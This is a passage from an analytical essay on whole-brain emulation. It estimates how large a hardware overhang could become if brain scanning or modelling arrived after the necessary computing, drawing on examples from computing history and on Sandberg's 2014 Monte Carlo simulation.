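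Hanson seems too optimistic in expecting gradual progress in scanning to lead to a more gradual transition. Better scanners lower the cost of each scan, but the economy may need only a few scans. If a scan costs a billion dollars and its owners run a million copies, the scan adds a thousand dollars to the cost of each copy. Investors would therefore be willing to pay for a very expensive scan, and the number of emulations would depend on the available computers, not the price of scanning. But the same incentive could bring the first scan forward, leaving less time for an overhang to build up.

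One reader asked Hanson why anybody would need to scan a brain at all. The reader suggested that researchers with a good model could simulate a baby and let it grow up. With enough computing power to run at ten times real time, twenty subjective years would take two calendar years. But a baby's brain has detailed wiring too, so the developers would have to scan one or know how brains wire themselves. Relying on that knowledge would replace the scanning problem with a harder modelling problem.

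If modelling were the last missing technology, warning of uploads would be least reliable. The same Roadmap author had "no good idea" how to estimate when researchers would learn to interpret scans and understand the underlying neuroscience. Early scans would give neuroscientists much new data, which ought to speed them up, but they might still have to solve hard problems in sequence, as in AI.

Uploads would arrive most suddenly if laboratories already had detailed scans of many people when somebody found the right model. They could apply the model to those scans without first completing a large industrial project, so governments would not have years of warning in which to negotiate. But there would be more people to copy, so copies of one person would be less likely to fill most jobs than if scanning were the last technology to arrive.

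### No emulations, or only bad ones

The scenario described so far has no emulations before the breakthrough. A few emulations might instead exist for years but run too slowly or behave too badly to be useful. One further discovery could then make them all useful at once. Either scenario can end in the same surplus of computing, but they would look very different to people living through them.

In the first history, no one has an upload to sell or talk to until the last technology is ready. The public sees papers about neurons, and perhaps the occasional simulation like C2, and has little reason to expect uploads soon. Sandberg describes the equivalent for AI, where the right insights finally come together "after endless disappointing performance over a long time". Most societies would be unprepared, and the first team to succeed would be tempted to cut corners on safety to keep its lead.

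In the second history, people know for years that emulation nearly works. Hanson wrote in 1994 about "proto-uploads", models that almost work but get some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions. He expected most of them to go crazy or attempt suicide. An emulation that reproduced only the fast responses of its cells, and so couldn't form new memories, might pass a short interview but would be useless as an employee.

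The discovery that repairs these emulations could spread faster than the first emulation would in the other history, because the owners already have scans, software and machines set up to run them, and know which jobs they want to fill. If the fault is in the model, they can correct the software and restart every copy. If the original scans missed some receptor or other molecule, they have to scan new brains, which takes much longer. The repair is therefore most sudden when earlier teams have recorded more than their models could use.

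Fixing a speed problem could also cause a sudden transition. Suppose engineers have an accurate emulation that runs at a hundredth of real time, as C2 did, because its processors spend most of their time waiting for messages from each other. A better way to pass messages could make every copy a hundred times faster on the same computers. The transition would be sharp even if the scan and the model had been ready for years.

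Years of bad emulations would also give governments and employers time to decide how to handle good ones. That would make the second history less of a surprise, even if the final step were just as fast. If flawed emulations were good enough for some jobs, employers would start using them early, and their numbers would rise before the flaws were fixed.

### The size of the overhang

The overhang grows in the same way as compound interest. Suppose a certain budget is just enough to run one emulation in real time, and the missing technology arrives D years later. If computing per dollar doubles every T years, there are D/T doublings during the wait, and the same budget then runs

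2^(D/T)

emulations. With a budget of a million dollars, this is Sandberg's overshoot.

| Years of waiting (D) | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 256 | 16 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 4,096 | 64 |

The doubling time of computing power per dollar matters as much as the length of the wait. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates that computing prices have fallen tenfold every four years over the long term, but tenfold every 10 to 16 years more recently, which gives doubling times of 1.2 years and 3 to 4.8 years. Over a twenty-year wait, the long-term rate would produce a 100,000-fold overhang and the slowest recent rate an 18-fold one.

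Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, and scanning or modelling is ready twenty years after a million dollars of hardware could first run one emulation. When the first emulation works, a million dollars runs 256 of them, at about $3,900 of hardware each. If computing had been the last technology to arrive, going from one emulation per million dollars to 256 would have taken twenty years. With scanning or modelling last, it takes only as long as people need to copy the files and free the machines.

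The formula gives the number of emulations a given budget could run, but it doesn't account for how much suitable hardware exists. If people owned $100 billion of it at the time of the breakthrough, they could run about 26 million emulations in real time. With no wait for the breakthrough, the same $100 billion would run 100,000. The total also rises if people spend more on computers each year, so the number of emulations that existing machines could run may grow much faster than the overhang in the table.

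Errors in estimating the computing an emulation needs also have a large effect. If the true requirement is ten times the estimate, a million dollars runs a tenth as many emulations. In the example, the number falls from 256 to about 26, as if the wait had been eight years shorter. If the requirement is a thousand times the estimate, a million dollars runs less than one emulation, so computing was the last technology to arrive.

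Owners can also use the overhang for speed. If an emulation's work divides perfectly among processors, the hardware for 256 real-time copies could run 16 copies at 16 times real time, or one copy at 256 times. Sotala points out that most programs do worse than this because of Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among processors, then n processors make the program faster by a factor of

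1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

The remaining work must be done in order, so it takes just as long however many processors there are. The table compares perfect division with f = 0.99, where one processor is the hardware for one real-time emulation.

| Copies running | Speed with perfect division (times real time) | Speed if 99% of the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 13.9 |
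| 4 | 64 | 39 |
| 1 | 256 | 72 |

Using the overhang to run a few very fast emulations would waste much of it, but running more of them at moderate speeds would waste little. Sixteen copies at 13.9 times real time still live through a combined 222 subjective years in each calendar year, and each could do nearly fourteen years of work on a problem that one mind has to follow from start to finish. Sotala notes that even a mind running 10% faster gains more than a month every year. Sotala also thinks that extra parallel hardware might let a mind hold more in working memory and follow several trains of thought at once, although for an emulation this would mean changing the brain's design.

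### Seven assumptions

The calculation is simple, but the argument for a sharp transition depends on seven assumptions about the world.

1. More computing does not itself bring the missing technology sooner. If Moravec's claim about AI also holds for brain research, cheap computers would help scientists trace neurons through images and test models against recordings. Scanning and modelling would then be ready soon after the hardware, and D would be small.

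2. Computing keeps getting cheaper while the field waits. If prices stopped falling ten years into a thirty-year wait, the overhang would be 16 instead of 4,096 at a doubling time of two and a half years. In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objects to Sandberg's 2014 simulation because it has costs approaching a permanent floor by about 2040. He accepts that progress may slow, but finds it very hard to believe that prices would soon stop falling forever while artificial computers remained far more expensive than brains.

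3. Existing machines suit emulations, and their owners can switch them over. Hanson's 1994 essay didn't rely on this, since he expected the population of uploads to grow as fast as factories could make new brains and bodies for them. Sotala gives an example of copying onto hijacked personal computers, in which a digital mind needing 10^13 FLOP/s could make 12,000 copies of itself. At the Roadmap's level 4 figure of 10^18, the same computers together would run one emulation at about an eighth of real time, even if the slow connections between them did no harm.

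4. Success is all or nothing, without partial or animal precursors. Hanson's proto-uploads support this assumption if they are too disturbed to employ. If flawed human emulations could do some jobs, or a working mouse emulation came years before a human one, the change would start earlier and people would see it coming.

5. Copies are useful at once. Hanson thought that even an upload with crude fingers and eyes could write novels or do mathematics. But he also wrote that each job is somewhat different and that a labour market takes time to absorb new workers. If that takes years, there could be a very large number of possible emulations and far fewer with anything to do.

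6. Nobody prepares in advance. Sandberg thinks that most groups would almost by definition fail to anticipate a late breakthrough, and that they have little incentive to maintain protections against something that seems unlikely. A government that did expect one could require licences for copying or limit how many machines emulations may use. Investors who expected one might do the opposite and build data centres for emulations before the first of them worked, which would make the overhang larger.

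7. Nothing else has already done the work or taken the machines. Hanson's 1994 scenario begins with the supposition that AI is hard, so that human labour is still valuable when uploads arrive. If AI systems can already do most jobs, an extra million emulated workers would earn much less. The owners of emulations would also have to outbid AI companies for computing, and the hardware that costs $3,900 per emulation in the example might not be for sale at that price.

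## What the history of computing shows about software that arrives after its hardware

The overhang calculation assumes that computers can get far ahead of the software that would use them, and that the surplus computing power becomes useful all at once when the software arrives. The history of computing provides evidence on both assumptions. The relevant facts in each case are how long the hardware had been fast enough before the software arrived, how large the jump was when it did, and how quickly people adopted it.

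### Emulators of old computers

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could not directly run programs written for the company's earlier machines. Thousands of businesses depended on one of these, the IBM 1401, so IBM built 1401 emulators into some of the new models. Customers could run their payroll and inventory programs unchanged, and the programs were useful from the first day because their owners already knew what they were for. But IBM developed the emulators together with the machines, so there was no surplus of hardware ready to run them, and use of the emulators spread over several years as customers took delivery.

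Today's computers have far more computing power than the home computers and game consoles of the 1970s and 1980s. Many of those machines used the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that typically ran at a million clock cycles per second (1 MHz), or a close relative of it. One modern emulator imitates the BBC Micro, a British home computer with a 2 MHz version of the chip, by translating blocks of 6502 instructions into instructions for the modern processor. On programs that only calculate, it reaches the equivalent of 15 GHz, or 7,500 times the original speed. Games run more slowly because the emulator has to keep the imitated graphics and sound chips in step with the processor. Even at the equivalent of 1 GHz, one fast computer could do the work of 500 BBC Micros.

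Surplus computing power never caused a sudden change in console emulation. Hobbyists wrote the first good emulators of 1980s consoles in the 1990s, at about the time home computers became fast enough to run one at full speed. After that, the number of consoles a computer could emulate at once grew only as fast as computers improved. Demand was also limited, since few people have a use for 500 copies of the same game. Demand for emulated people could be much larger, because employers might want many copies of a good engineer.

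### A processor rebuilt from photographs

In 2010 the Visual 6502 project released a simulation of the 6502 chip, made without the designers' drawings. *Pruning the Unchangeable* (Li, 2026) describes how enthusiasts photographed the chip layer by layer, traced the shapes of the conducting regions, and turned them into a network of transistors and wires. The program treats each transistor as a switch that joins two wires while a third is on. Whenever an input changes, the program repeatedly updates the affected wires until their states stop changing.

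This is very like whole-brain emulation. The photographs are the scan, the rule for transistors is the model, and neither records what any part of the chip is for. Li's own simulation covers a whole game console, the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), with about 27,000 transistors. The console's graphics chip keeps track of moving figures in some 2,300 tiny stores of electric charge. Nothing in the program labels these as a memory, but they work as one because of how the wires connect them. The traced network doesn't include the capacity of each store either. The simulators use the number of connections a wire has as a substitute, and that is good enough to run *Super Mario Bros.*

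Simulations of the 6502 chip's transistors are very slow. According to NESdev Wiki's *6502*, a page by hobbyist developers, the first version ran in a web browser at about one clock cycle per second, a million times slower than the original chip. Within about a week, a version in the programming language C reached about 1,000 cycles per second. It was still a thousand times slower than the chip, even though it ran on a computer perhaps two million times faster. Simulating the transistors therefore took about two billion times as much computing power as the chip provided.

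A later C program, *perfect6502* (2014), simulates the same transistors more efficiently. The table compares these programs with the BBC Micro emulator, which reproduces only what each instruction does.

| Year | Program | What it represents | Speed relative to a 1 MHz 6502 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Visual6502, in a browser with animation | Transistors | 1/1,000,000 |
| 2010 | Visual6502, rewritten in C | Transistors | 1/1,000 |
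| 2014 | perfect6502 | Transistors | 1/150 |
| 2020 | perfect6502 | Transistors | 1/30 |
| About 2020 | BBC Micro emulator | Instructions | Up to 15,000 |

On processors of similar age, the program that emulates the 6502's instructions is up to 450,000 times faster than the one that simulates its transistors. So the same computer can run thousands of 6502s in real time at the instruction level but not even one at the transistor level. Between 2014 and 2020 perfect6502, the transistor simulator, became five times faster relative to the original chip. If that rate continued, it would reach real time in about 2033, 58 years after the 6502 went on sale. Li's console simulation is still about 316 times slower than the real console, which dates from 1983.

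The Roadmap's estimates for levels 4 to 6 allow for an equally wide gap. If a brain emulation has to include much more than firing neurons, the extra detail could require enough computation to eliminate the overhang, even after decades of hardware progress.

The 6502 is also relevant to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how far computation can be reduced after the first success. Programmers could emulate the chip without simulating its transistors because the manufacturer had documented what each instruction was supposed to do. Li tried to reduce the computation without such knowledge. About 80% of the simulator's recalculations change nothing, but Li could prove in advance that skipping was safe for only about a fifth of all recalculations. Skipping these, together with other improvements, roughly doubled the simulator's speed. That supports Yudkowsky's doubts that large savings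 are possible without understanding the system. But the chip is a harsh test because it tolerates no errors. When Li left out a fraction of a percent of the deepest recalculations, the simulation went wrong within 1,000 steps. Brains keep working as cells die and signals vary, so they may tolerate much cruder shortcuts.

Extra processors did not make the simulated console run faster. When Li simulated its two main chips on two threads, which can run on separate processor cores, the simulation became about 15 times slower. A version for a graphics processor was about 11 times slower. Someone with many processors could run many simulated consoles, but all at the same slow speed. The spare hardware in an overhang might likewise be easier to use for running more brain emulations than for running each one faster.

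Special hardware did much better. Within months of the 2010 release, an enthusiast had loaded a version of the transistor network onto a chip with reconfigurable circuits. It ran at the original 1 MHz and replaced the processor in an Atari 2600 console well enough to play *Space Invaders*. If brain emulation also needs special hardware, the chips that people already own would be of little use when the first emulation worked.

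### A chess champion on a 1994 computer

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips made specially for chess. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how much computing a modern program would have needed to play as well.

Hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and limited how many positions it could examine in each game. It played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs, which gave its Elo chess rating at each limit. Hippke then matched the limits to the processor speeds of past years. At 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish still had a rating of 2850, the same as Kasparov's. The 100 MHz Intel 486, introduced in 1994, runs about 70 million instructions per second. With modern software, an ordinary desktop computer could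 therefore have matched the champion three years before a supercomputer did.

The gap between what the hardware could do and what programs of the time did was a little over ten years at its widest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. It shrinks on very slow machines, where no program can do much. Hippke didn't run Stockfish on an actual 486, and gave it a gigabyte of memory, which was very rare in 1994. Hippke thinks a realistic amount of memory would shorten the gap by less than a year.

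Chess had a hardware overhang of about ten years, but no sudden jump followed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A jump of four years in 2008 stood out because the rest of the trend was so regular. In 2006 a program on an ordinary PC beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, about twelve years after the hardware had become fast enough. By then chess programs had been improving at a roughly constant rate for decades.

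Computer chess improved gradually because even a mediocre program could play. Programmers could add a small trick, see the program's rating rise a little, and sell or publish the result. A brain emulation with a serious fault in its model might do nothing useful, so improvements could have no visible effect until the last one.

The overhang of 1994 also looks larger in hindsight than it was. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separates three sources of progress: better programs, bigger computers, and programs adapted to bigger computers. Some of the chess knowledge in modern programs also came from having large computers play huge numbers of games. Programmers in 1994 couldn't have done that, so they couldn't have just written Stockfish and run it on a 486. To match the winner of the 1995 computer championship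 on that year's hardware, a modern program would have needed about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, a much smaller advantage than it has at today's level of play.

Software has contributed about as much as hardware to recent gains in computer chess. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The old version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the new one, while computers of similar price had become only eight times faster. Hippke concludes that hardware accounts for 30% to 50% of the gain in rating, and software for the rest. The tests used fast games, and longer ones might give a different split.

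### Solvers and other algorithms

For their 2010 argument, Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware improves AI. *Why early singularities are softer* mentions chess, text processing and computer vision as fields where it had, partly by letting researchers use larger datasets. But the post adds that better software often seemed to bring larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

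Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied progress in chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, machine learning and the solvers that companies use for planning. In many of these areas, the gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware. Grace warns that people tend to write about fields that are improving quickly, so the figures may be too high for algorithms in general.

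Optimization solvers provide the cleanest measurements, because every old version can run on the same computer. A linear programming solver finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a recipe. Mixed-integer solvers handle the harder case where some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns crews to flights. The table compares Grace's figures with those for mixed-integer solvers in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015).

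| Problem | Period | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Unspecified years before 2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1991–2015 (hardware from 1993) | 570,000 | 780,000 |
| Simulations of magnetic materials | 1970–1995 | 1,000 | 10 million |

The last row comes from a report that argued for spending more on such simulations, which was a reason to choose an impressive example. The other two rows suggest that a solver from the end of the period, run on a computer from the beginning, would have been thousands or hundreds of thousands of times faster than the software available then, so in hindsight the hardware overhang was enormous.

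In mixed-integer optimization, the gap between what software did and what the hardware allowed closed steadily. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that solvers doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years on a benchmark of 1,892 problems, with the hardware held fixed. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), no single technique explains these gains, which come from decades of small improvements to many parts of the programs.

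One release of a leading solver did make a large jump, running almost ten times faster than the version before it. Programmers had finally built in cutting planes, along with some supporting features. Cutting planes are extra constraints that rule out useless answers without excluding any valid whole-number solution, and mathematicians had known about them since the 1950s. A chart in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) labels this step "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The theory, computers and paying customers already existed, as they might for a late breakthrough in modelling. But at a doubling every 13 months, a tenfold gain equals only about three and a half years of ordinary progress.

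Average rates of software progress hide larger jumps on individual problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* partly attributes the smooth trend to the fact that it combines many problems of different difficulty. Grace found the same pattern in solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Two years of progress barely changed the solving time for some problems and cut it to a tiny fraction for others. Emulating a human brain is a single problem, so its history could look more like one of those than like the average of 1,892 problems.

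*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared hardware and software progress by running modern SAT solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on modern computers. The new solvers on old computers did at least as well as the old solvers on new ones. However, the paper notes that programmers design solvers around the features of new hardware, and chip designers respond to what software needs, so nobody can completely separate the two kinds of progress.

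Algorithms don't always improve as fast as hardware. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors, a statement that *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* calls bold. But a review in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that only 30% to 43% of algorithms improved faster than hardware on moderate-sized problems (about a million items of input). For the rest, most of the gains came from faster machines. Some simple tasks have no hidden overhang, because the first obvious method is already close to the best possible.

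### Neural networks

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students won an image-recognition contest with a program called AlexNet, which mislabelled about 15% of the pictures while its competitors mislabelled about 25%. Yann LeCun, who had pioneered the type of network they used, explained the win in an email that Grace reprints. He wrote that the method was an old one of his own with a few added tricks, and that the new part was a "ridiculously efficient implementation" on graphics processors, the chips that draw images in computer games. It let the team train a network in about a week on one machine, so they could spend eight months trying out variations.

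Here a surplus of suitable hardware did exist. Manufacturers had made the chips for gamers, and a small university group could afford them. But the surplus had not existed for long, because graphics processors had become easy to program for other purposes only a few years earlier. For most of the method's history, computers had been too slow and the collections of labelled pictures too small. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) finds that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, and that the trend itself was very short.

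Programs that play the board game Go followed a similar course. A commenter on Christiano's post attributed their large improvement mainly to new hardware that made neural networks practical, since the algorithms were relatively old. One neural-network program, KataGo, can run on a single processor core and hardly look ahead, yet still reach a strong amateur rank that older programs could not reach on large clusters. Training the network takes far more computing than using it, so the first team to train a good one already has enough machines to run a great many copies. This kind of overhang arises even when the hardware arrives last. Emulations would have less of it, since a scan replaces training.

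Developers of large language models had far more money than they were using. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, at a cost of millions of dollars. The largest technology companies were then spending tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment, and any of them could have paid for a much larger model straight away if it had been sure of the result. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, are around 2 × 10^25 operations, about seventy times as many. Spending kept rising for years afterwards, as more investors became convinced with each model and as companies ordered chips and built data centres.

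Two things that slowed this growth might not slow emulations. AI developers didn't know how good a larger model would be until they had trained it, and each better model needed another, more expensive training run. Someone who had talked to one working emulation of an engineer would know roughly what a thousand copies could do, and making the copies would need no new research. But once the idle machines were full, companies would still have to wait for new chips and buildings, as AI developers have.

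Use of language models spread much faster than investment did. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to software developers from 2020, but most people did not hear of it for the next two years. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a version anyone could talk to, and it had an estimated 100 million users two months later. People already had the phones, computers and internet connections they needed. This is good evidence that software can reach a very large number of people within months. It is weaker evidence about how quickly software can replace workers, because a person can try a chatbot in an evening, whereas an employer has to reorganise work before replacing anyone.

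The leading developer did not get far ahead either. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its index of AI capabilities with 166 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and was better at software engineering. That fits Hanson's view that rivals soon copy or rediscover useful methods. But every leading AI company could train its own model from text that was easy to collect, and a detailed scan of a human brain would be harder for a rival to reproduce.

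### Jumps measured in years of progress

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, mainly to learn how abruptly AI might advance. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If planes had been getting 10 km/h faster every year and a new model was 500 km/h faster than the last, that would be a jump of 50 years.

By 2020 the project had examined 37 trends. Grace reports ten events that clearly put a measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and five more that put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too irregular to support firm conclusions about them. The researchers had looked for trends that people suspected had jumped, so the 32% of trends that had a large jump is an upper limit for technology in general.

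None of the fifteen clear cases was software. The ten large ones include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, a very long bridge, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor. The five smaller ones are a warship, a fast aircraft, two tall buildings and pellets shot into space. The study included two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. Two trends are too few to show that late software never causes a jump.

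The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, resembles the hardware overhang more closely than any of the software cases do. Until then, ships held the record for crossing the ocean, and they had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes had been improving much more quickly, but they couldn't fly far enough. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of the record ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time aeroplanes had the range, sixteen years later, they were about four times as fast as the ships.

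Rockets were getting faster unnoticed because they lacked range, just as computing power would build up while a scan or a model was missing. Grace notes that intercontinental missiles also had to be far faster than aeroplanes from the start, because a missile without that speed would fall short. Someone watching the trend in rockets could have predicted the jump in speed. Similarly, someone who knew how much computing an emulation needed could say now how large the overhang would be in any future year.

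By this measure, if the scan or the model arrives twenty years after the hardware, the price of an emulation jumps by twenty years of progress. That would be a bigger jump than any in chess or solvers, but smaller than the ten largest in the study. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, found that jumps of more than ten years seemed rare. But it left out cases where a measure first rises from zero, as the number of working emulations would.

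A technology can also break a record well before it is widely used. Regular passenger aeroplane service across the Atlantic didn't begin until 1939, twenty years after the first non-stop flight, because manufacturers had to design better aircraft and build them one by one. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than the same weight of ordinary explosive, but Grace could not show that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. Unlike aircraft or nuclear weapons, the first emulation could be copied onto machines that already existed, but it could still be too expensive to matter if its level of detail were high enough.

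### When more computing brings the software sooner

The sharp transition can happen only if cheap computing doesn't bring the missing technology sooner, but several of these cases suggest that it does. LeCun's networks became successful when graphics processors let researchers try many versions quickly. Chess programmers used bigger computers to find better ways of judging positions. Some ideas are useless on small machines, so nobody develops them until larger ones arrive. Hippke cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that growth in computing has mattered far more to AI than clever algorithms.

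If cheaper computers shorten the wait, the overhang shrinks quickly. In the earlier example, a million dollars paid for 256 emulations after a twenty-year wait. If researchers used the cheaper computers to finish in ten years, the same money would pay for only 16. Those 16 would arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare, but the change would be much less sudden.

Solvers, however, are evidence that software progress doesn't simply follow hardware progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes a comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020, in which the algorithms kept improving quickly even after hardware gains had stalled. Cutting planes were also neglected for decades while computers got thousands of times faster. Faster computers gave programmers the opportunity to use them, but someone still had to decide that the old theory was worth another try.

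In emulation, how long hardware sits idle probably depends on which technology arrives last. Modellers could use surplus computers to test more rules for how cells behave, though this would help less if they lacked recordings to test the rules against. In scanning, computers can trace nerve fibres only after microscopes have produced the images. A long wait with idle hardware is therefore easier to imagine if scanning comes last than if modelling does.

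## 2014: a simulation of which technology arrives last

The size of the overhang depends on how long computers have been ready when the scan or the model arrives. The examples so far have assumed a wait of ten, twenty or thirty years. In 2014 Sandberg tried to estimate it with a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. For each of 100,000 possible futures, he recorded the year of the first emulation, the technology that arrived last, and how many emulations one could then run for a million dollars. His is still the only published simulation of the question.

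### How one run works

Each run has seven steps.

1. The program picks the level of detail an emulation needs. It draws from a bell curve centred near level 5, where the emulation tracks the electrical state of small segments of each neuron, with a spread of one level. This follows the views of the 2007 Oxford workshop. The level fixes C, the computing power needed to run one emulation in real time.

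2. It picks B, the project's budget for computing, between one million and one billion dollars. Every tenfold range is equally likely, so half of the projects have less than about $32 million.

3. It makes up a future for computing prices. Sandberg starts from historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. For each run the program draws a new data set of the same size from theirs, using some points several times and leaving others out. It then fits an S-shaped curve, which rises and eventually levels off, at a height that differs from run to run.

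4. It finds the year when the budget buys enough computing. If M is the computing power per dollar in that year, then M × B = C.

5. It picks a year within the next 30, so by 2044, when serious research on scanning and interpreting whole brains begins. Sandberg means the point at which small exploratory scans give way to an industrial effort.

6. It picks how long scanning and modelling take from that start. For scanning, the average is ten years with a standard deviation of ten, and the program drops the minus sign from any negative result. Modelling has a standard deviation of 30 years.

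7. The first emulation arrives in the year when the last of computing, scanning and modelling is ready.

Sandberg bases the decade he allows for scanning on the Human Genome Project, but he has no such comparison for modelling. Researchers won't know which past problems modelling resembles until they know what kind of problem it is, and by then it will be too late for a forecast. He also assumes that the modelling problem can be solved. He doesn't try to estimate the chance that emulation is impossible, either because brains are not computable or because no scan can capture the relevant data.

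The program waits until a project can afford an emulation in real time. A project willing to run a slower one could succeed earlier.

### When emulations arrive, and what holds them up

Among the successful runs, a quarter produce an emulation before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% of cases produce one before 2040. In 20% of runs, the computing curve levels off too low for anyone ever to build an emulation. If those runs are included, half of all runs have succeeded by the early 2070s.

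Computing arrives last in 56% of runs, modelling in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg doesn't say whether these are shares of all runs or only of the successful ones. In a second version of the simulation, 51% of runs fail for lack of computing, but computing is last in only 32%, so the 32% can't include the failures. If he counted the same way in the main version, then in every 100 runs computing is last in about 45, modelling in 28 and scanning in 6, and 20 never succeed. Modelling or scanning is therefore last, leaving a hardware overhang, in roughly one run in three.

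Emulation may arrive early because it needs little detail, because the project is well funded or fast, or because computing prices are favourable. Most late arrivals are cases where emulation needs a great deal of computing. Cases limited by scanning or modelling tend to come earlier than those limited by hardware, partly because Sandberg assumes the research begins by 2044, while computers may not be powerful enough until the end of the century.

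If computing arrives last, part of the warning would come from emulations of small animals, which laboratories could afford before human ones. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many connections as a human brain. If the computing needed rises in proportion, and computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a mouse emulation becomes affordable about 25 years before a human one. If modelling arrives last, there may be no animal emulations to give a warning, because emulating a mouse could require the same missing knowledge as emulating a human.

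### How large the overshoot is

If M is the computing power per dollar in the year of arrival, the overshoot is

1,000,000 × M / C

When computing arrives last, the project's budget has only just become large enough for one emulation, so M × B = C and the overshoot is a million dollars divided by B. Budgets range from $1 million to $1 billion, so the overshoot is between 1 and 0.001. At the middle budget of $32 million, the overshoot is about 0.03 and each emulation needs $32 million of hardware. The price has to halve five times before an emulation costs a million dollars, when Sandberg thinks it begins to compete with human workers. At one halving every two and a half years, that takes about twelve years, or 25 years if the first emulation needed a billion dollars of hardware.

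When scanning or modelling arrives last, the overshoot can be far larger. Sandberg plots every successful run by its arrival date and overshoot. He reports that half of the runs fall in the densest part of the plot, where the overshoot is below 1,000, while "the 25% percentile" reaches several billion and "the 10% percentile" reaches 10^16.

This wording is ambiguous. Three quarters of cases normally exceed the 25th percentile, which is impossible here because most runs have computing last and an overshoot of at most 1. He probably means that the top quarter of runs exceed several billion, but he doesn't say which runs he is counting. If he means all successful runs, more than half of those with scanning or modelling last have an overshoot in the billions, since they make up only 43% of the total. If he means only the runs with scanning or modelling last, a quarter of them do. The figure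 of 1,000 has the same problem, because the plot includes the runs with computing last, and these may supply most of its densest part. So it doesn't show that a typical late breakthrough in modelling has an overshoot below 1,000.

The overshoot can reach the billions because the computing curves rise so high. In the middle scenario, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10^26 instructions per second in 2100, so a million dollars would run about 77 billion emulations at level 5. The most extreme cases assume that the brain is unexpectedly simple and that the breakthrough comes after computers have become this cheap. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible these cases are.

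Physical limits suggest that many of his scenarios are not plausible. In the top 5%, a dollar buys at least 3 × 10^52 instructions per second by 2100. He cites a theoretical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. Energy is a problem even in the middle scenario. Under the Landauer limit, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. If each instruction erased a single bit, the million-dollar machine with 77 billion emulations would need 2.2 terawatts, a large part of the world's present electricity supply.

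Sandberg also extrapolates the energy efficiency of computers, and after 2050 his scenarios increasingly approach or break the Landauer limit. Beyond that point engineers would need reversible operations, which avoid erasing bits, or progress would slow. But the overshoot figures leave out the cost of electricity, although in most of his runs the first emulation uses more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world now generates. He draws the energy scenarios independently of the computing scenarios, even though chips that are cheap for their speed are usually efficient too.

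### Other trends in computing

Sandberg reran the simulation with different assumptions about computing prices and changed nothing else. One version uses an older data set by the economist William Nordhaus. Another replaces the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential, which never levels off.

| | Main version | Nordhaus's data | Plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of successes arrive before | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
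| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Runs that never succeed | 20% | 51% | None |
| Computing last | 56% | 32% | Most |
| Modelling last | 35% | 51% | Few |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Few |

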